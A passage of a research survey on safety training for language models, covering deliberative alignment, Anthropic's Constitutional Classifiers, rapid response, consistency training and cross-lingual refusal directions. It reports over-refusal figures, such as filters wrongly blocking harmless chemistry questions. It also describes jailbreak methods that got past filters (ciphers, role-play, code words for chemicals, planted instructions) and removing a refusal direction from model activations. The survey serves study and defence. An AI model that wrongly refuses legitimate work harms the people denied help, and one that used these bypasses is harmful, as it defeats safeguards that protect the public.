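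For Deepthought, putting the rules in the prompt also worked better against PAIR than training on reasoning derived from them. The attack succeeded on 56% of requests with the rules in the prompt and 80% after training. For Llama 3 8B, training worked better, and the attack succeeded on 78% of requests with the rules in the prompt and 38% after training. A developer therefore couldn't predict the effect of training on a policy by testing it in the prompt.

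### Rewarding refusals that give reasons

Some of the case-based training examples still contained bare refusals, or faulty reasoning that led to harmful help. Jin and colleagues therefore developed CADA (case-augmented deliberative alignment), which uses reinforcement learning. For each of 500 harmful requests, the model writes several responses with the short rule and relevant cases in its prompt. The reward *r* is

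- −1 if the model helps with the request
- 0 if it refuses without reasoning
- 1 if it reasons and then refuses

The method then subtracts the running average of past rewards. If that average is 0.6, a reasoned refusal counts as +0.4, a bare refusal as −0.6 and harmful help as −1.6. As reasoned refusals become common, training will therefore discourage bare ones, even though they are safe. A separate penalty, based on the *KL divergence* (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ), keeps the model close to its original behaviour:

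objective = average of [(r − average past reward) − 0.01 × KL(new model, old model)]

The reward checks only whether some reasoning is present, because Jin and colleagues found that the reasoning was generally sensible whenever the model refused. The reward doesn't cover harmless requests, so the KL penalty is the main protection against over-refusal, and it seems to have been enough in these tests. On Llama, CADA cut PAIR's success rate from 44% to 20% and over-refusal from 12.0% to 10.9%. On Deepthought, over-refusal fell from 11.2% to 8.8%, but PAIR's success rate fell only from 84% to 76%.

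The results table for CADA leaves out training on plain refusals, which did better on Deepthought. After training on plain refusals, PAIR succeeded 51% of the time and the persuasion attack 6%, compared with 76% and 23% after CADA. Jin and colleagues also didn't compare CADA with the same reinforcement learning applied to detailed rules, so most of the benefit may have come from the reward and the KL penalty rather than the cases.

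### Why two studies rank the methods differently

Wang and colleagues found that guided reasoning resisted PAIR better than plain refusals did. In about 60 attempts, the attack succeeded 68% of the time against guided reasoning and 96% of the time against plain refusals. Jin and colleagues found the reverse on Deepthought. The teams used different judges, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Each team applied one judge to all its models, and a judge would have to favour one kind of answer heavily to create gaps of 28 points in opposite directions.

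The training data differ more. Wang and colleagues mixed 5,000 harmful requests with 30,000 ordinary ones, which would have kept their plain-refusal model from refusing everything. They also started from models without safety training and had GPT-4o write the reasoning. Jin and colleagues used finished models that wrote their own reasoning, so the training could teach them little they didn't already know.

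Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that the source of the reasoning matters. They trained six student models on policy-based reasoning written by seven teacher models. Larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer students. A weak teacher could also damage a student's general ability. Training on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model cut a 14-billion-parameter student's scores on general tasks by 48% to 57%.

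When the students gave unsafe answers, their internal representations tended to be closer to those of the same model before training. Pathmanathan and Huang measured this closeness as the cosine similarity

(h_trained · h_original) / (|h_trained| |h_original|)

where each *h* is a model's internal representation of the last token of the answer. They had each student write eight answers and kept the one with the lowest similarity. This cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three test sets, and it still worked after reinforcement learning. It also lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%.

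They attribute the unsafe answers to behaviour left over from the original model. That is plausible, but the answers' similarity to the original model's is weak evidence on its own. Training mainly taught these models to refuse, so any answer that isn't a refusal would probably look more like the original model's, whatever the cause.

For many of the requests that drew an unsafe answer, the students also gave safe answers more than half the time. This is a stricter test than the one used by Wang and colleagues, who checked whether at least one of many answers was safe. The result suggests that students of this kind can often recognise the harm but don't act on it consistently.

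### Does the reasoning change the decision?

All these methods assume that what a model writes before answering affects whether it refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) on four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests from difficult test sets and up to 6,750 harmless ones, and four guard models voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

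They first trained a simple classifier to predict whether each model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal representation at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier scored the refused request as the likelier refusal 84% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the input.

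By that stage the model has read the whole request, and Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an obvious case may need no further thought. A classifier can also predict a decision before the model has made it. For example, if requests from one test set usually end in refusal, the classifier could predict many outcomes correctly just by recognising that set's style.

Their next experiment is harder to explain away. They cut the reasoning off after the first 20% and had the model give eight final answers from that point, then repeated this with longer portions. If *q* is the share of refusals among the eight, the disagreement is

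4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning. If every case were alike, that would mean about 95% of the answers going the same way. Since the rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome, little of the decision can depend on it. The first fifth could still matter, though.

Ri and colleagues tested the overall effect of reasoning by giving each request 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, then comparing the majority decisions. Between 70% and 97% of decisions stayed the same, depending on the model and the type of request. Reasoning made three of the models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and it made GPT-OSS more likely to refuse both. Changing up to 30% of decisions is a substantial effect, but it wasn't an improvement in judgement, because no model became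 less likely both to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones.

In 15% to 34% of responses, the model's reasoning swung from favouring refusal to favouring an answer, or the other way. Although this looks like real weighing of arguments, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from before and after each swing and found no significant change in the refusal rate for 71% to 92% of the swings. Most swings happened when at least 95% of the final answers already went one way. When a swing did change the refusal rate, the rate nearly always moved in the same direction as the reasoning.

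### Better judgement or more caution?

Ri and colleagues then tested nine published defences intended to make models think about safety. Three of them insert reminders into the model's reasoning at run time. On Phi-4, these three cut harmful answers from 47% to about 33% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 39% to about 71%.

The other six retrain the model. STAR-1 is the closest to deliberative alignment, with 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies. RAPO uses preference pairs that favour more safety analysis for riskier requests.

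| Model | Before: harmful answered | Before: harmless refused | STAR-1: harmful answered | STAR-1: harmless refused | RAPO: harmful answered | RAPO: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 6% | 41% | 46% | 35% | 35% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 71% | 21% | 39% | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| Phi-4 | 47% | 39% | 36% | 45% | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27% | 45% | 72% | 15% | 44% | 68% |

(These tests are deliberately hard, so the rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.)

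STAR-1 made three models more cautious and GPT-OSS far less so. Ri and colleagues conclude that the training methods generally exchange one kind of error for the other and don't improve both. One way to check is with *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory that separates judgement from caution:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

The function *z* turns each share into a position on a bell curve. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of request has a d′ of 0. Under the usual assumptions, d′ stays the same if the model only becomes more or less cautious.

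The rates Ri and colleagues report imply that STAR-1 barely changed d′ for Qwen3 (0.43 to 0.34) or Olmo (0.26 to 0.28), which supports their conclusion. But RAPO raised d′ to 0.78 for Qwen3 and 0.93 for Olmo, so it improved those models' judgement as well as making them more cautious. RAPO lowered d′ for Phi-4 and GPT-OSS, which after training refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

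Ri and colleagues studied only models of moderate size, so their results may not apply to the largest ones. They also tested whether reasoning matters when the model answers, not whether it helps during training. A model that practises explaining why requests are harmful could learn to recognise harm as it reads, without needing the explanation. That would reconcile the two results, since Wang and colleagues found a large benefit from training on guided reasoning. Their reasoning model also made better use of new advice in the prompt, so reasoning may also have helped when it answered.

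*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for including reasoning in training. Its reinforcement learning gives separate rewards for assessing the request's safety in the reasoning, keeping the whole response free of harmful content, giving a final answer that agrees with the reasoning, and offering useful advice. A 7B reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and trained this way gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of WildJailbreak requests. Removing only the reward for assessing safety raised this to 10.4%, and removing the reward against harmful content instead raised it to 33.6%.

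The method still made the model more cautious. Before training, it refused an average of 4.7% of the harmless requests in three test sets. That rose to 47.7% after training without harmless examples and to 22.3% after training with them. The version trained with harmless examples gave safe answers to 96% of harmful requests, up from 52% before training. If safe answers count as refusals, d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.5, so the model also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the three harmless test sets comes from the same source as the training examples, which may make the result look better than it is.

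The attack tests are less convincing. The trained 7B model answered every PAIR request safely, but PAIR had lowered the untrained model's safe answers only from 52% to 49%. In Jin and colleagues' tests, PAIR raised Deepthought's failure rate from 6% to 84%. Sun and colleagues seem to have used a much weaker version of the attack, or a model it was poorly suited to.

They also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Before training, it gave safe answers to 95% of the requests in a test of safety reasoning, but its reasoning met the test's standard only 38% of the time. Many of its safe answers must have followed poor reasoning, which fits Ri and colleagues' argument. After training, 99% of the answers were safe and 73% of the reasoning met the standard. Cutting that reasoning short and sampling new answers, as Ri and colleagues did, would show whether the better reasoning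 influenced the decision.

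## Constitutional Classifiers and the cost of keeping definitions current

Training a model to reason about a policy still leaves the decision to refuse with the model that answers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate guard models that, for a few very dangerous subjects, can block a request or cut off an answer even when the chat model would help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

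Part of the reason was that refusal training had given disappointing results. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a model to refuse attacks that had succeeded against it, but the refusals didn't reliably carry over from one setting to a new one, such as from ordinary text to code.

### From a written list to a filter

The process starts with a constitution, Anthropic's name for a short safety policy that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content in plain language. The published example for chemical weapons forbids only a few categories, such as acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. It permits more than a hundred, from the chemistry of cooking to making a sandwich. Forging an ID and hacking into hospitals are also on the permitted list, because this filter is meant to catch only chemical weapons content and other harms are left to the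 chat model's own training.

Anthropic turns the list into filters in four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests for the entries on both sides of the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Automated tools multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
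3. Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary requests and answers to reduce false alarms.
4. It trains one filter on inputs and another on outputs.

Each example gets its label from the process that generated it, so nobody has to label thousands of conversations by hand.

The output filter has to work while the chat model is still writing. After each token it estimates the probability *p* that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Its training loss is

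L = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, p)

where *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and the sum runs over every position in the answer. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p when *y* is 1 and −log(1 − p) when *y* is 0. The first term keeps the filter close to ordinary language modelling. In one check, harmful information got out before the filter stopped the answer in about 1.2% of attacks.

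The trained filters run without the list. The input filter's prompt describes the task briefly, but the finer distinctions exist only in the weights. To forbid another chemical or permit a new topic, Anthropic therefore has to generate new examples and retrain the filters. Sharma and colleagues reduced over-refusal this way, by looking for harmless subjects that an earlier filter had blocked, adding them to the permitted side of the list and retraining. They also recommend testing each new version for old weaknesses, since a filter can improve overall and still become more vulnerable to one kind of attack.

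Training a model on one definition of harm can make it worse at applying a new one. Filters built from Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse when the model had already been through ordinary safety training. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the two definitions conflict. For example, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful may struggle to apply a list that forbids only some of it.

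A developer could avoid retraining a filter by supplying the policy as text. Sharma and colleagues also tested this, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter with only a prompt, which in one version included 32 worked examples. The trained filters stopped more attacks than any of the prompted ones, added fewer refusals and cost less to run.

### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 participants to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. Participants were given ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

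They submitted 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but none contained such answers to all ten. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks that much should be hard to get past, so this test is weak evidence that a usable filter would hold up.

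The programmer Simon Willison objected to the target. He thought that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend their choice with a simple calculation. Suppose that making a weapon takes 50 steps, and that a fully detailed answer gives a novice a 95% chance of completing a step while a half-detailed one gives 50%. The best participant got six fully detailed answers out of ten across all their reports. If the other four were half-detailed, the average chance of completing a step would be

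0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps is then about 8% (0.95^50) without the filters and about 0.0002% (0.77^50) with them. This calculation assumes the steps are independent and a failed step ends the attempt. Real attackers can ask follow-up questions and try again, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, so the true benefit would be smaller. Willison's objection still applies to any harm that takes only one or two good answers.

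The participants' prompts also allow a comparison between the filters and refusal training. On a random tenth of these prompts, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input filter cut this to 2%, and adding both filters cut it to 0.5%. This comparison probably understates the effect of refusal training, because people had written these prompts to get past the filters and had often changed the question so much that even an unprotected model gave little harmful help.

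### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku that took less compute to run, using the chemical weapons list and a much longer list of permitted content. They tested these filters on about 10,000 machine-generated attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the attack success rate fell from 86% with the chat model alone to 4.4% with the filters.

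This is good evidence that the filters generalise to new attack methods, because 5,681 of the attacks used disguises absent from the filters' training data. But the result is probably somewhat optimistic. Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping refusals within limits, and they don't describe a separate set of attacks for the final test.

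The filters had little effect on ordinary users on average. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. The effect was larger for chemistry. In 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, the chat model refused 3.6% and the filters blocked another 3.4%. The filters wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem seems to be that a small model doesn't understand advanced chemistry well enough to apply the list.

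The length of the forbidden list probably also affects how often filters wrongly refuse. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Guard models that cover a dozen broad hazards have to draw many more boundaries between allowed and forbidden content.

The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so nearly all of this extra cost came from the input filter.

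In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a filtered model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it over a week. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, harmless code words for dangerous chemicals, and instructions planted in the prompt. These were all familiar types of attack, and the filters had been trained on many kinds of jailbreaks and translations, so training on examples of a type of attack evidently doesn't protect against every instance of it.

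The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week.

### What changed in 2026

The code words worked because the output filter saw only the answer. A recipe that refers to its ingredients as food flavourings looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the message that set up the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness and a related one, in which an attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text for the model to reassemble. These tricks also make the chat model less capable. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference is worrying because it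 suggests that attackers could find disguises that damage the answers less.

Cunningham and colleagues made three changes. They replaced the separate filters with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save money, they had a cheap filter screen everything and pass only suspicious conversations to an expensive one. Finally, they replaced the cheap filter with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the chat model's own internal representations:

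p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the representation that the chat model has already computed at that point in the text, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the formula takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate filter. The probe also uses harm signals that chat models often compute but don't act on. Its mistakes overlapped less with a separate filter's than two separate filters' mistakes overlapped with each other, so the final system averages the probe's and the filter's scores for suspicious conversations.

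| System | Running cost (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then both | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

(A serious weakness is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.)

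The saving in compute is large. In its summary of the work, Anthropic puts the extra compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The evidence on robustness is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues rank the final system first because it had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, at 0.005 per thousand attempts, but that rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage system's rate, the same number of attempts would have turned up fewer than two on average, and even at the first version's rate, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. The three newer systems together had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first version. This comparison is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps, though the rewards, questions and guarded models also varied between tests.

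Anthropic also says refusals fell by 87%. That figure compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which came from different filters and an earlier sample of traffic. Compared with the rebuilt first version in the table, refusals fell by about 32%. The final system refused slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic reports that American and British government testers examined several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also published findings on models from different developers. For some kinds of malicious request, it needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, but it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

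Specialists outside the reward programme got further than its paid participants. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that these specialists found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Filters like these make attacks take much more effort, but a developer has to expect that some will succeed and that the filters will need updating.

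### Learning from the first successful attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) plan for that in *Rapid Response*. (This is Alwin Peng, not the Peng of the language-game study.) After a jailbreak succeeds, they have a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful goals. They then add ordinary requests, retrain a guard model on the mixture, and adjust its threshold to keep refusals at about their previous level.

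They tried this with six types of attack on three chat models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. After the guard model had learned from one example of each type, the average attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for variants it hadn't seen. When the guard model learned from the observed examples alone, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full set of imitations.

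The unseen variants closely resembled the observed attacks. For ciphers, the guard model was trained on two codes and tested on a third. The results show that one example can protect against other attacks in the same family, but not that it protects against a new family. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules to block the attacks. These rules worked well on the observed types and noticeably worse on variants, much as refusals tied to cue words do.

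The method also requires the developer to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and they admit that the method is a poor fit where a single answer could cause great damage. It is better suited to weapons projects that need weeks of questions, if the developer spots them early enough.

Rapid response keeps a filter up to date with new attacks, but it doesn't help when the definition of harm changes. The saved examples could then become a problem, because their labels are based on the old definition.

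### Copying the answer to the plain request

Saved refusals go out of date in the same way. For example, when OpenAI moved from flat refusals to safe completions, many refusals written under the old policy would have become bad examples. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) calls this *specification staleness*. It also describes *capability staleness*, in which training on answers saved from an older, weaker model makes the new model less capable.

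Their solution is to save no answers at all. They give the current model a plain harmful request, record its refusal, and train it to give the same response when the request arrives in disguise:

L = −log p(y_plain | x_disguised)

This is the usual loss for refusal training, except that *y* comes from the model itself. It directly trains the consistency that Broomfield and colleagues proposed as a goal. Irpan and colleagues used only requests that the model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples for each model.

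On one set of jailbreaks, which mixed types that were and weren't in training, the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests that looked harmful and that the model still answered also fell substantially, to about 75% on average across two small test sets. A gentler version trains the model's internal representations of the disguised request to match those of the plain one. That model answered 88% of the harmless requests, but jailbreaks still succeeded 38% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for the version that copies answers. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce the over-refusal, which seems likely given how much such examples helped in other experiments, but they didn't test it.

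The evidence that training on old answers makes models worse is mixed. When Irpan and colleagues used refusals written by the previous generation of models, jailbreak resistance was sometimes better than with fresh refusals and sometimes worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless requests on one test after training on its predecessor's answers, but the old answers lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. In a separate experiment on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results than fresh answers in almost every comparison. A gap of one generation may be too small to matter much.

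The consistency training paper didn't test what happens when a policy changes, but argues that the model's fresh answers will follow the new policy automatically. This is true only once the model has learned the new policy for plain requests, which takes other training. Consistency training therefore saves the developer from rewriting the jailbreak data, but it can't introduce a new definition of harm. It would also copy any mistakes the model makes on plain requests.

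A newer version adapts better to unfamiliar attacks. In Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the model writes its own answer to the disguised request during training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the plain request, then scores every token of that answer:

δ = log p_current(token | disguised request) − log p_frozen(token | plain request)

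A large δ means the disguise made the token much more likely, and training reduces such differences. It therefore corrects the model's current mistakes instead of training it on answers recorded beforehand.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. The models resisted about 99% of these adaptive attacks, compared with 87% for models trained on recorded answers. The 87% comes from the paper's abstract, but the introduction gives it as the share of cases the attacker broke, which would make the older method far worse. Training on recorded answers also lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points, a loss that the new method largely avoided. The general ability tests covered science, mathematics and following instructions, so they didn't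 measure whether the models had started refusing harmless requests that sound alarming.

### What it costs to stay current

Anthropic has published figures for some of the costs of its filters and not for others:

| Type of cost | Figures in Anthropic's publications |
|---|---|
| Writing and labelling | None |
| Red teaming (paying people to attack the system) | $95,000 and about 4,720 hours for the prototype; $55,000 and about 3,700 hours for the public challenge; about 1,740 hours for the final 2026 system |
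| Retraining | None |
| Running the filters | 23.7% extra in 2025, about 1% in 2026 |
| Wrongly refused requests | 0.38 points extra in 2025; 0.05% of traffic refused in 2026, including any correct refusals |

Synthetic data removes most of the labelling work, but people still have to write the list of permitted and prohibited subjects, check the examples and decide borderline cases. Most of the published chemical weapons list covers permitted subjects, so much of the effort may go into describing what the filter should allow.

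The $95,000 spent on red teaming the prototype comes to about $20 per estimated hour, well below what security specialists normally charge, and it excludes the cost of Anthropic's own staff. The expense recurs with each new system. In May 2025, Anthropic started another reward programme for the filters on Claude Opus 4. Automation may bring the cost down, though attackers can automate their work too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* describes an automated system that found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours in October 2026.

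The lack of a figure for retraining matters most, because retraining is the work that a changed definition adds directly. The 2026 design may require it more often. A linear probe works on the internal representations of one chat model, so Anthropic presumably has to train a new probe for every model it releases, even if the list stays the same.

The overhead of running the filters is the best documented of these burdens and has fallen the most, to about 1%. That is no longer much of a reason to leave filters out, at least for a developer that can read its own model's internal representations. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface usually can't read these and would have to pay for a separate filter.

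A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in every million requests. These refusals won't be spread evenly, as the 2025 results on chemistry questions showed. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. Chemists and biologists doing legitimate work are the most likely to be wrongly refused.

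## Other languages and other countries' norms

Anthropic trained its filters on translated examples as well as English ones. Much other safety training relies mainly on English, and developers hope the refusals will carry over to other languages. Even if the refusals do carry over, the definition of harm behind them may not suit another country's norms.

### Harmful requests in translation

In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 and other leading models were much more likely to help with harmful requests when these were translated into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites this result and another finding that training on human feedback cut harmful answers by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. Those studies tested models that have since been replaced, but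 *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, still finds that safety behaviour often degrades outside the languages in which a model learned it.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, measured how many failures remain after training in English alone. They trained Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on harmful requests with safe answers, once in English only and once with translations added. The tests, AdvBench-x and MultiJail, are sets of translated harmful requests that date from 2023. These are the attack success rates, averaged over several languages, with GPT-4o as the judge (the paper's main text doesn't mention retries):

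| Model | Safety examples | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | English only | 1.16% | 3.87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | English and other languages | 0.19% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3 8B | English only | 5.88% | 23.39% |
| Qwen3 8B | English and other languages | 1.82% | 8.29% |

English training looks sufficient for Gemma 2 on AdvBench-x but not for Qwen3 on MultiJail, so a developer who tested only the first combination could be misled. AdvBench-x may be the easier test because many of AdvBench's alarming words are probably still alarming after translation. Gemma 2 also started with low failure rates, 3.80% on AdvBench-x and 12.32% on MultiJail, and the English examples removed about two-thirds of its failures on each.

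Miao and colleagues changed less than 1% of each model's weights, choosing those connected with chains of neurons that are active together when the model refuses harmful requests. They explain the transfer between languages with an approximation. For one small training step on English examples,

change in Swahili loss ≈ −η (g_Swahili · g_English)

Here η is the step size, and each *g* is a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise that language's loss fastest. A training step that improves refusals in English also improves them in Swahili if the two gradients point in similar directions, but has no effect on Swahili if they are at right angles. Including Swahili examples in training adds a term, proportional to the squared length of g_Swahili, that always lowers the Swahili loss.

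A developer may not need examples in every language, though. In another experiment, Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma 2's training data, then tested the model on that language. Across five languages, the average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 10.10% to 3.87%. The rate fell from 13.65% to 2.86% in Nepali, but only from 13.02% to 7.30% in Bengali.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 1.54% of the English requests in AdvBench-x and 48.56% of the Swahili ones. Gemma 2 failed on 0.96% and 5.18%, respectively. So weak protection in Swahili isn't inevitable, even for models of similar size and age.

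### Refusal directions

Some researchers have looked inside models to find out why refusals reach certain languages and not others. A *refusal direction* is a pattern in a model's internal representations that is associated with refusing. To compute it, researchers average the representations of many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

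They can then remove this pattern from the model's representation *x* of any text. With r̂ as the direction scaled to length 1, the altered representation is

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

To measure transfer, researchers compute the refusal direction from requests in one language and remove it while the model handles requests in another. If the model then answers requests it used to refuse, the refusals must have depended on that direction.

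Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, did this for 14 languages. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who studied guided reasoning.) Removing the English direction made models comply with many more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or higher. Models therefore seem to use much of the same internal mechanism to refuse across languages.

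The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests were often less clearly separated outside English, which would weaken the signal to refuse.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The unaltered model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These starting points make raw changes hard to compare, because compliance in Tajik can rise by only eight points. Ivanova therefore measures the share of the possible rise that actually happened:

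Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A value of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that the model refused more often. Her compliance rates give these values:

| Direction computed from | Tested on English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
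| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The English direction affected all four languages, so even the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik shared some of the mechanism behind English refusals. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik were much weaker, and neither removed refusals in its own language. Ivanova concludes that they didn't reliably affect any language. That seems slightly too strong, since the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. The Bashkir and Tajik columns are also unstable, because there were so few refusals to remove.

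She also tried the reverse, adding the English direction to make the model refuse more. Compliance with harmful requests fell to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

Several features of the experiment could have made transfer look weaker than it is. Ivanova computed every direction at the same layer, but Bashkir's resemblance to English was strongest in later layers and Tajik's in earlier ones. The requests were machine-translated, and the people who checked them relied on Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of the three languages. The model also sometimes complied without giving harmful help. In Belarusian it complied with about 24% of requests, but only 16% counted as successful attacks.

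Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared directions without removing them. They computed how much of the English direction reappears in the corresponding direction for another language:

share retained = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

For Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, the share was below 10% in almost every model tested, and sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. Native speakers had rewritten the translated requests with local cultural details, but this barely changed the directions. The language therefore seems to have mattered more than the cultural setting.

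This measure may be a poor guide to how a model behaves. Swahili had by far the highest share in Llama, yet Llama 3.1 8B failed on nearly half of the Swahili requests in Miao and colleagues' test. The two teams used different requests and perhaps different versions of Llama, but the comparison is a reason to test a model's answers as well as its representations.

### Local forms of shared harms

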